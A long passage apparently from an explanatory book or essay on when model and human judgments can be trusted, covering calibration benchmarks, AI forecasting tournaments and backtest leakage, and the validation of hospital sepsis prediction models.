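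*OmniDecisionBench* tests whether a confidence cutoff that a company sets for a System One model on familiar tasks still works on a new one. Using all the datasets but one, the benchmark sets the cutoff so that 5% of the answers above it are wrong, then applies it to the remaining dataset. On the first group of datasets, this worked fairly well for Jev's multiple-choice answers. The cutoff accepted 81% of them, and 5.5% of those were wrong. On a second, smaller group, it accepted only 19%, and 10.8% of those were wrong.

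Averages also hide large differences between tasks. With a single cutoff, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers about charts and printed text were wrong, compared with 10 to 12% of those that needed general knowledge or dealt with everyday pictures. A company that tested only charts and printed text would greatly underestimate how many wrong answers its cutoff accepts on the other tasks.

A model's confidence can also become less useful for spotting errors while its average still matches its accuracy. In another test, *OmniDecisionBench* showed the answer options as a picture instead of text and left the question unchanged. Jev's accuracy fell by about six points and its average confidence fell by almost as much, so its average calibration barely changed. But among the more confident half of its answers, the error rate rose from 3.2% to 8.8%. Jev's confidence had dropped overall without dropping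 on the particular answers it got wrong.

Sharma and colleagues cite two related findings about other models. Linwei Tao and colleagues evaluated 80 language models in 2025 and found that well-calibrated models didn't necessarily give their wrong answers the lowest confidence. M. Fomin found in 2026 that programs that screen messages for attacks performed considerably better on datasets they had trained on than on a dataset left out of training.

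### Noticing that a case doesn't fit

One long-standing way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to reject any case where the model's top probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) showed that unfamiliar inputs tend to receive lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones, though some still receive high confidence.

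Sharma and colleagues tested how well this works for System One models. They took 54 tickets and removed the correct department from the list of options. One version of the list included "none of the above". In the other, every option was wrong, so an ideal model's confidence would drop. The last column of the table gives the chance that an ordinary ticket receives higher confidence than one with only wrong options. A value of 50% means that confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds of ticket.

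| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Confidence on ordinary tickets | Confidence with no right option | Chance of telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 56% | 99% | 89% | 77% |
| Laya (English version) | 100% | 84% | 48% | 82% |
| Kev-9B | 98% | 91% | 43% | 99% |

Jev was by far the most accurate of these models on ticket priority, but the worst at noticing when no answer fit. Accuracy on ordinary cases is evidently a poor guide to this ability. The sample is small, but the gap between Jev and Kev-9B is too large for a few tickets to explain.

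Jev did better in the Bonn study, where it recognised 77.6% of out-of-scope requests. In Sharma and colleagues' test, a neighbouring department can look almost right when the correct one is missing, whereas a customer request that fits none of the Bonn study's 150 purposes is often about something else entirely. The Bonn dataset has been public since 2019, so Jev might have learned from it, while Sharma and colleagues' tickets were new.

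It also matters whether the options include "unknown". *OmniDecisionBench* includes 1,640 pairs of questions about people in pictures. In each pair, one question lacks the information needed to answer it, so the right answer is "unknown", and the other includes added text that settles it. Jev chose "unknown" for 89% of the questions that lacked information and answered 98% of the others correctly. For the ticket with the missing account type, the only options were the five priorities, so Jev could express doubt only by dividing its probability between them. A developer could ask a second question, such as whether the ticket states the account type, and ignore the priority if the answer is no, but this works only for gaps the developer thinks of beforehand.

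Even with an "unknown" option, Jev gave unsupported answers to the incomplete questions over 25 points more often when *OmniDecisionBench* showed the options as a picture.

### Why a low score doesn't identify the cause

A benchmark score can be low because either of Kahneman and Klein's conditions failed, or because the answer key is wrong. Researchers can usually tell these apart only by changing one thing and repeating the test:

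| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Have careful people check a sample | Many of the "errors" turn out to be right |
| Missing information | Add the missing fact | Accuracy rises |
| A case that needs working out | Let the model reason, or state the consequences | Accuracy rises |
| A misunderstood question | Reword it | Accuracy changes |
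| An unfamiliar kind of case | Train on similar cases, or give the same case in a familiar form | Accuracy rises |

On the emotion dataset, wrong labels could easily be mistaken for poor judgment. Suppose a model recognises the true emotion 90% of the time and is 90% confident. If 30% of the labels are wrong, at random, the model will agree with only about 64% of them, so it will look mediocre and overconfident by 26 points, though it is neither. Jev's accuracy was 58.5% and its calibration error was 28 points. Two open models, one of them much smaller, were almost as accurate, at 57.1% and 56.9%. The similar scores would fit with wrong labels limiting all three models, but the models could also share a weakness. Someone would have to check the labels by hand to find out.

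Jev's poor results in African languages look more like a failure on unfamiliar cases, because the task is the same in every language and Jev did well in English and French. Deußer and colleagues add that the languages Jev handled badly in reading comprehension were mostly the same ones it handled badly when sorting texts by topic, and they conclude that the language, not the task, causes the decline. But both datasets use sentences from the same translation project, so poor translations could lower both scores. Having fluent speakers answer the same questions could settle whether the translations are at fault.

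More than one cause can apply to a single case. A legal question in a language that a model hardly knows may be both unfamiliar and hard, and giving the model time to reason won't help much if it misreads the text. In the FrozenLake game, the rules were in plain English and the whole map was visible, so neither wrong labels nor missing information can explain Jev's failure. Its confidence was also nearly the same whether it was right or wrong, averaging 70% for correct moves and 69% for wrong ones. In blackjack, where the cards on the table mostly determine the right choice, Jev was right in 99.9% of the decisions it made with at least 90% confidence.

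High scores can also mislead. TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in English, Jev scored 94.3% in the subjects that require calculation and 91.3% in the rest. Both open models did worse in the calculation subjects, as one would expect when models answer without working through the steps, and so did Jev on a comparable Chinese exam. Deußer and colleagues suspected that Jev had seen the MMLU questions in training.

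Jev's accuracy didn't change when every option was moved to a different letter, so it hadn't simply memorised the letters. When the questions were hidden and only the options were shown, its accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Neither test can rule out that Jev memorised the questions along with their answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, because a model that recalls an old answer would get the new question wrong.

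## Forecasts scored against later events

Kahneman and Klein expected everyone's intuition to fail on long-term political forecasts and share prices, because they thought those environments had no valid cues. Language models now answer thousands of questions about elections, prices and sport before anyone knows the answers. A model can't have memorised these answers, as it might with older exams like MMLU, because the events hadn't happened when its training ended.

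### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. The questions all closed within a 46-day period after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models. The answer was "yes" for 40% of them. Each model read the question and the rules for settling it, reasoned in writing, answered yes or no, and gave a probability of "yes" from 0 to 100.

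Nel scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who knew only that 40% of the answers were "yes", and forecast 40% every time, would score 0.36 (0.6²) on the "yes" questions and 0.16 (0.4²) on the rest, an average of 0.24. A model has to score below 0.24 to show any ability to distinguish between individual questions.

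Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, only about 5% better than the constant forecast. Its most confident forecasts were too confident. It gave 20 events an average chance of 95%, and 14 happened. It gave another 36 an average chance of 5%, and 7 happened.

The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. Nel concludes that they forecast worse than the constant 40%, and that long reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 reasoned by far the longest and scored worst. These scores are probably too harsh. GPT-5.2 gave a number of 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions. If it had expected 299 answers of "yes", it would have been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65.3% of the time. It must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in "no". A correct "no" given with 95% confidence should score 0.0025, but it scores 0.9025 if the 95% is treated as the chance of "yes". The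 other three models seem to have made the same mistake on some questions.

Comparing each model's confidence in its own answers with its accuracy avoids the problem. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80.1%, about 15 points above its accuracy, and it was wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence. Claude's average confidence was 73.8%, and its accuracy was 69.3%. The models were overconfident, as Nel says, but we can't tell from the scores whether the other four models' forecasts contained information beyond the base rate.

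### Results by subject

Claude's results varied by subject. In the table below, the last column is the score for always giving the share of "yes" answers in that subject:

| Subject | Questions | Claude's accuracy | Claude's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 83 | 75.9% | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 78.7% | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Elections | 24 | 75.0% | 0.172 | 0.165 |
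| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 36.4% | 0.240 | 0.198 |
| Financial markets | 8 | 75.0% | 0.203 | 0.109 |

The constant forecast has an unfair advantage here, since nobody knew these shares in advance. Claude still beat it in sports and entertainment, but lost to it on both kinds of price. This is what Kahneman and Klein would predict, but there were only 19 price questions, and several may have depended on the same rise or fall. Accuracy alone can also mislead. Claude was right on 75% of the election questions, but answering "no" to all of them would have been right 79% of the time.

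### ForecastBench and the market price

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger benchmark that keeps adding new questions. The original version had 1,000 questions whose answers were not yet known, and superforecasters and members of the public also forecast 200 of them. Each round now has 500 questions, half of which a program generates from regularly updated records such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half come from websites where people bet on or forecast events.

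In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, which often concern one-off events. The institute thinks computers have a natural advantage on the other half of the questions, which mostly require looking up data and base rates.

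The superforecasters had forecast only once, in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasters who answered different questions, and it accepts that the comparison gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to comparing new AI systems with such an old human result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the question, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

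A second difficulty is that forecasters see the market's own price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, works out how well someone would do by copying that price. ForecastBench reports a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The scores on market questions in August 2026 were roughly these:

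| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models get no news, and without the price they did barely better than always forecasting 50%. When given the price, they were less accurate than the price itself. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat it, and their advantage could be luck given the number of tests.

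This is the closest these forecasting benchmarks come to testing amortized judgment, although some of the models reasoned before answering. What the models had learned in training helped very little on these questions, and much of the information they needed was probably newer than their training data. They also lost accuracy by adjusting a good estimate, like a person who overrules a formula that is usually right.

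### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for AI bots and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of those questions.

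Metaculus compares the combined forecast of the best bots with that of the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average scores so far:

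| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots nearly closed between 2025 and 2026, and neither 2026 result is statistically different from zero. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots did best against the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no questions, though Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

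Individual professionals still did well. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

An AI program also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people finished third and fourth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours, by his estimate, with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing.

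The win is weaker evidence than the contests with professionals, because the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also rewards being closest to the right answer for longest, which helps a program that can check the news all day. But the win wasn't an isolated success, since the forecasting company Preseen's bot had come third in the spring Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen.

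### What the bots do before they answer

The leading bots don't give their answers in a single pass. The Forecasting Research Institute describes how Cassi's system works:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It collects recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another language model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

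Hindustan Times says how much time and money Liang spent on his bot but not how it works. It says the best systems generally combine models from different companies and have them investigate parts of the question and debate the answer.

Reading current news seems to matter most. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, calls search arguably the most critical part of good forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews 11 analyses by Metaculus along with outside research, reports that removing search made that system's Brier score 3.6 times worse in a test on future events. Among 39 bot makers, those who used more sources of information tended to score higher, though they may also have taken more care over everything else.

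Averaging helps too, because a language model can give quite different forecasts when asked the same question twice. The system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* therefore averages five separate forecasts. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak forecasters makes a team worse. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

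Many developers also correct the final probabilities with Platt scaling, which works like temperature scaling but can also shift every forecast towards "yes" or "no". It improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Some developers also limit how high or low a forecast can go, because a bot occasionally misreads an open question as already settled and submits a forecast near 0% or 100%, and one such mistake can cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

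### When the answer leaks into the test

Results on future events can take months, so developers often backtest a system, meaning they test it on past events. Outcomes can leak into these tests if the model read about the event in training or if its search returns an article written afterwards, for example because the search engine has the wrong date for the page. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. One study in the Metaculus review found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

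A few leaked answers can account for a small difference in scores. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. A forecaster as skilled as the superforecasters who already knew 3 answers in every 100 would also score 0.108. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of their search results, but the share of affected questions could be higher because a system may read many results for each question. They also tested the system on 64 questions whose answers were still unknown. It scored 0.100, but they say 64 questions are too few to distinguish it from the market.

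Another well-known claim rested on 177 past Metaculus questions, where a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Before Platt scaling, the model had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. The result also didn't hold up on a different set of questions. The Metaculus review therefore cautions against relying on backtests as evidence of superforecaster skill, but it does not reject backtesting altogether, since some systems developed with strict date limits later did well on live questions.

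### Predicting prices

Tests that use share prices are especially prone to leaks. Suppose a researcher gives a model trained on text up to 2025 the news from January 2023 and asks which shares to buy. Its training text reports that Nvidia's sales soared over the next two years, so it may choose Nvidia regardless of the January news. Removing the company's name may not help if the article describes its products. A clean test has to use price changes from after the training data ends, which leaves few months of data and perhaps only one kind of market, such as a rising one.

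The Financial Times tested an AI system, markets and human superforecasters on past interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Dominus, the AI did about as well as the market. But according to its output, the AI relied on published trackers of market expectations, so it may have done little more than repeat the market's forecast.

Trading with real money rules out leaked answers, because the outcomes aren't yet known when the trades are made. Several companies report profits. FutureSearch's Kalshi account started with $100,000 in June 2026 and had grown by 6% by early September. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by FutureSearch's founder that the company's share portfolio is beating the stock market by 25%, but adds that this could be luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

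Luck could explain even that last result, because people heard about it only after it turned out to be extreme. Someone who starts with $35, stakes everything on an even bet each time and wins 16 times in a row ends up with about $2.3 million. The chance of doing so is 1 in 65,536, so if a million people tried it, about 15 would succeed. Most people don't bet like this, and the developer may well have skill. To show it, he would need a record of all his forecasts, or of what all similar bettors earned.

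Profits like these may also not last, for the same reason that Kahneman and Klein called share prices unpredictable. If many traders use similar AI systems, their bets will move prices until the systems' forecasts are no longer profitable to trade on. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told The Straits Times that AI systems will soon dominate the betting sites and that it may then be too late for ordinary investors to profit.

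### Looking further ahead

Almost all the evidence about AI concerns short-term forecasts. KalshiBench covered 46 days and the Metaculus Cup about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

People's forecasts get less accurate as the deadline moves further away, even when the forecasters are highly skilled. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

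For models, the closest evidence is the Daily Oracle benchmark, which the Metaculus review describes. As the models' training data aged over four years, their accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Letting the models look up news reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The benchmark tests the effect of outdated knowledge rather than the effect of forecasting further ahead.

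Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans are still better than AI at forecasting the coming years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, a forecast nobody could check for 14 years. Even then, one outcome would be almost no evidence of whether 7% was right.

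Questions like "if the Democrats win, how will the chance of a stock market crash change?" matter most for decisions, but they are harder to score because one of the two possibilities never happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the models of the time on such questions about a year earlier, and that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

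The gap between forecasters and the market shrinks on uncertain questions, even without a longer deadline. Dominus compared 423,396 forecasts with market prices and found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. When the price was near 0% or 100%, it usually pointed to the right answer, so forecasters had more to lose than to gain by disagreeing with it. On uncertain questions the price contained less information, so there was less for them to miss. This fits the idea that skill matters less as validity falls, though the price reflects only what bettors know, and there may be valid cues they haven't noticed.

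### More regularity, or more reading?

The bots' success shows that events a few weeks or months ahead have a good deal of regularity, as the human tournaments had already suggested. The status quo usually continues, and half of the market questions on ForecastBench have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. The bots' success doesn't show that Kahneman and Klein were wrong about long-range prediction.

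Most of the bots' advantage seems to come from the amount they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that human forecasters often use judgment in place of research that would take too long. A bot can do in half an hour what would take the author a week, and can base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travel plans for another. These documents contained valid cues that few people would have looked for.

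Consistency probably explains some of the rest. Averaging several forecasts reduces random variation, as averaging the ratings of Goldberg's clinicians did, and Platt scaling corrects errors that lean the same way across many questions. Neither adds new information about the event. But these gains look small compared with the effect of search, and people can average their forecasts too, as the Metaculus professionals do.

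The tournaments can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of judgment, because the bots and the professionals choose their own sources. Metaculus could test this by giving both teams the same articles and no others. If the professionals then did clearly better, the bots' tournament results would be due more to wide reading than to judgment. The professionals would also have to work without AI, since many human forecasters now use it for research.

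## Fast judgments in hospitals

Unlike most election forecasts, a warning about a patient changes what doctors do next, and so changes the record that would show whether the warning was right. This happens with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Kahneman and Klein praised nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies before tests did, and software companies have since tried to give hospitals similar early warnings for adults. Earlier treatment works better, and the patient's temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results are already in the hospital's computers.

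Clinicians may have valid cues for recognizing sepsis, but they get poor feedback on their judgments because no single test can confirm whether a patient had it, and the definitions hospitals rely on disagree. Applied to 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, three standard definitions gave counts of 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes as a weighted sum of cues, like the formulas that outperformed Goldberg's clinicians.

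Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan:

- Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.
- The model gave alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so a doctor would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.
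- It missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%.
- It caught only 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The Michigan researchers also measured how well the scores ranked patients, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

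Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the training labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team ignored scores that came after a doctor had intervened, when a warning is of little use.

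Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. The model's weak performance was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

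### What the second version improved

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted cues, and a hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. Epic trained it on "Sepsis-3", a clinical definition that requires signs of organ damage together with a suspected infection. Researchers have now tested it in several places:

| Hospitals | Adjusted to local patients? | Did staff see the alerts? | AUROC per hospital stay |
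|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Yes | Yes | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Yes | Yes | 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, Massachusetts | Yes | No | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
| Tufts Medicine, Massachusetts | No | No | 0.86 |

The first four results come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital stays. The old version of the model ran in the background on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the improvement isn't due to a difference in patients.

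Most alerts are false because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, where the model ranked patients most accurately, a cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but about four in five flagged patients did not have it. Across the four health systems, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Judging a model by one score per patient also makes it look more accurate than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain that researchers usually take a septic patient's highest score from the last few hours before sepsis began, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. Hospital staff don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. When Tuttle and colleagues compared each score at Tufts with what happened in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell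 from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

At Mass General Brigham the drop was much smaller, from 0.89 to 0.84. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also checked whether the model detected sepsis before doctors suspected it. When they used only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from signs that a doctor was already worried. But using only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order didn't change the AUROC, and Wong, Currey and colleagues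 found only a small drop in a similar check.

The better results fit the prediction that models improve when their labels are closer to the truth, but they can't confirm it because Epic changed the cues, the type of model and the local adjustment along with the labels. Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. The new version did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, but those hospitals also had less sepsis and shorter stays. To isolate the effect of the labels, Epic would have to train the same model once on the old labels and once on the new ones, then test both versions on the same patients.

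A single cutoff doesn't suit every hospital. The cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many more cases than expected or receive many more false alarms.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Medical imaging offers a clearer case because researchers changed one thing at a time. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

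The network could have taken a shortcut by recognising where each X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would give an AUROC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. A network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Hospitals use different scanners, and technicians place small metal markers on the image in different ways.

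Zech and colleagues then chose training images so that pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals that supplied them. The network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on new images from those hospitals rose above its score in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the gap, though the researchers couldn't list every feature the network used.

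A doctor who worked at both hospitals might also learn that pneumonia is more common among Mount Sinai patients, and would be right to use that knowledge there, but would know that it didn't apply in Indiana. The network had only the image, and nothing in its training had rewarded it for separating the condition of the lungs from where the image was taken.

### Do the warnings save lives?

An accurate warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured effects on care or patients.

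Randomised trials show that alerts can speed up treatment. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. In a Thai hospital, alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

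The evidence that sepsis alerts reduce deaths is weaker, because it comes from studies that didn't assign patients at random. The best known is of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a Johns Hopkins University system that monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But clinicians may respond faster to patients with obvious infections, who could be easier to treat, and statistical adjustments can only account for recorded differences between patients.

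The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats Johns Hopkins's own claim that TREWS has cut deaths by nearly 20%.

A second system, COMPOSER, warns nurses of possible sepsis in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis before and after its introduction, 6,217 in all. The death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 17%, which implies a drop from roughly 11% to 9%. The study began in January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, so other changes in the hospital could account for some of the fall.

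The strongest evidence that an early warning system saves lives comes from CONCERN, which uses nurses' intuition as a cue and isn't specific to sepsis. According to the plan for its trial, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the system looks for patterns in nurses' records that suggest they are watching a patient more closely. For example, a nurse who feels uneasy may check a patient's pulse more often than the schedule requires. In 2025 Sarah Rossetti and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or not. Patients in the units that used it had about a 36% lower risk of death at any given time. Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was about 25% higher, perhaps because staff noticed problems sooner.

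CONCERN fits Kahneman and Klein's account well, since the software passes on a nurse's worry even when the nurse can't explain it. The result also suggests that some of this information had not been reaching people in hospitals who could act on it.

### How an alert spoils its own feedback

Once doctors start acting on a model's warnings, the hospital's records no longer show how accurate the warnings are. Suppose a model watches 1,000 patients for a serious illness that early treatment can often prevent:

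1. At first the model runs silently. It flags 100 patients, of whom 40 become seriously ill, as do 10 of the other 900. So 40% of its alerts are right, and it catches 40 of the 50 cases, or 80%.
2. The hospital switches the alerts on. With a similar group of 1,000, doctors treat all 100 flagged patients, and treatment prevents 30 of the 40 illnesses.
3. The records now show 10 illnesses among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest. Only 10% of the alerts look right, and the model seems to catch only half the cases.
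4. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it learns that patients with the warning signs usually stay well. It gives them lower scores, doctors stop treating them early, and they become ill again.

The model was equally accurate throughout, and the better the treatment works, the worse the model looks. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found the same effect in simulations and propose a correction:

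true share of correct alerts = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

- **P(D | A)** is the share of flagged patients who become ill according to the records.
- **P(A)** is the share of all patients whom the model flags.
- **CE** is the model's effect on the share of all patients who become ill. It is negative if the model prevents illness.

In the example, illness fell from 50 to 20 patients in 1,000, so CE is −0.03. The formula gives 0.10 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.40, the original figure.

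The hospital can't observe the 50 illnesses that would have happened, so it has to estimate CE from how well the treatment works. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points, and doctors treated 5% of patients before the alerts and 15% afterwards. Then CE is −0.30 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05, or −0.03.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect, which the hospital can't fully check without a trial. The correction also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet apply to sepsis models that produce a new score every 15 minutes.

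Successful treatment makes a correct warning look wrong. The typhoid doctor had the opposite problem, because his own actions made his wrong diagnoses look right. In both cases, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the doctor had acted differently.

A sepsis model can also produce errors like the typhoid doctor's. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors take a culture, such as a blood sample, and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The records will then show a case of sepsis and a correct alert. Unlike the typhoid doctor, the model hasn't made anyone ill, but its alert prompted the culture and antibiotics that made it count as correct.

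Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and that the hospitals had used alerts from the old version for years. This is only partly reassuring, because prevented cases and wrongly labelled ones could cancel out in the total. The evidence from Mass General Brigham and Tufts is stronger. The model ran there without staff seeing its scores, and its AUROC per stay was similar, so the alerts probably don't explain most of its measured accuracy.

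### Doctors as a safeguard

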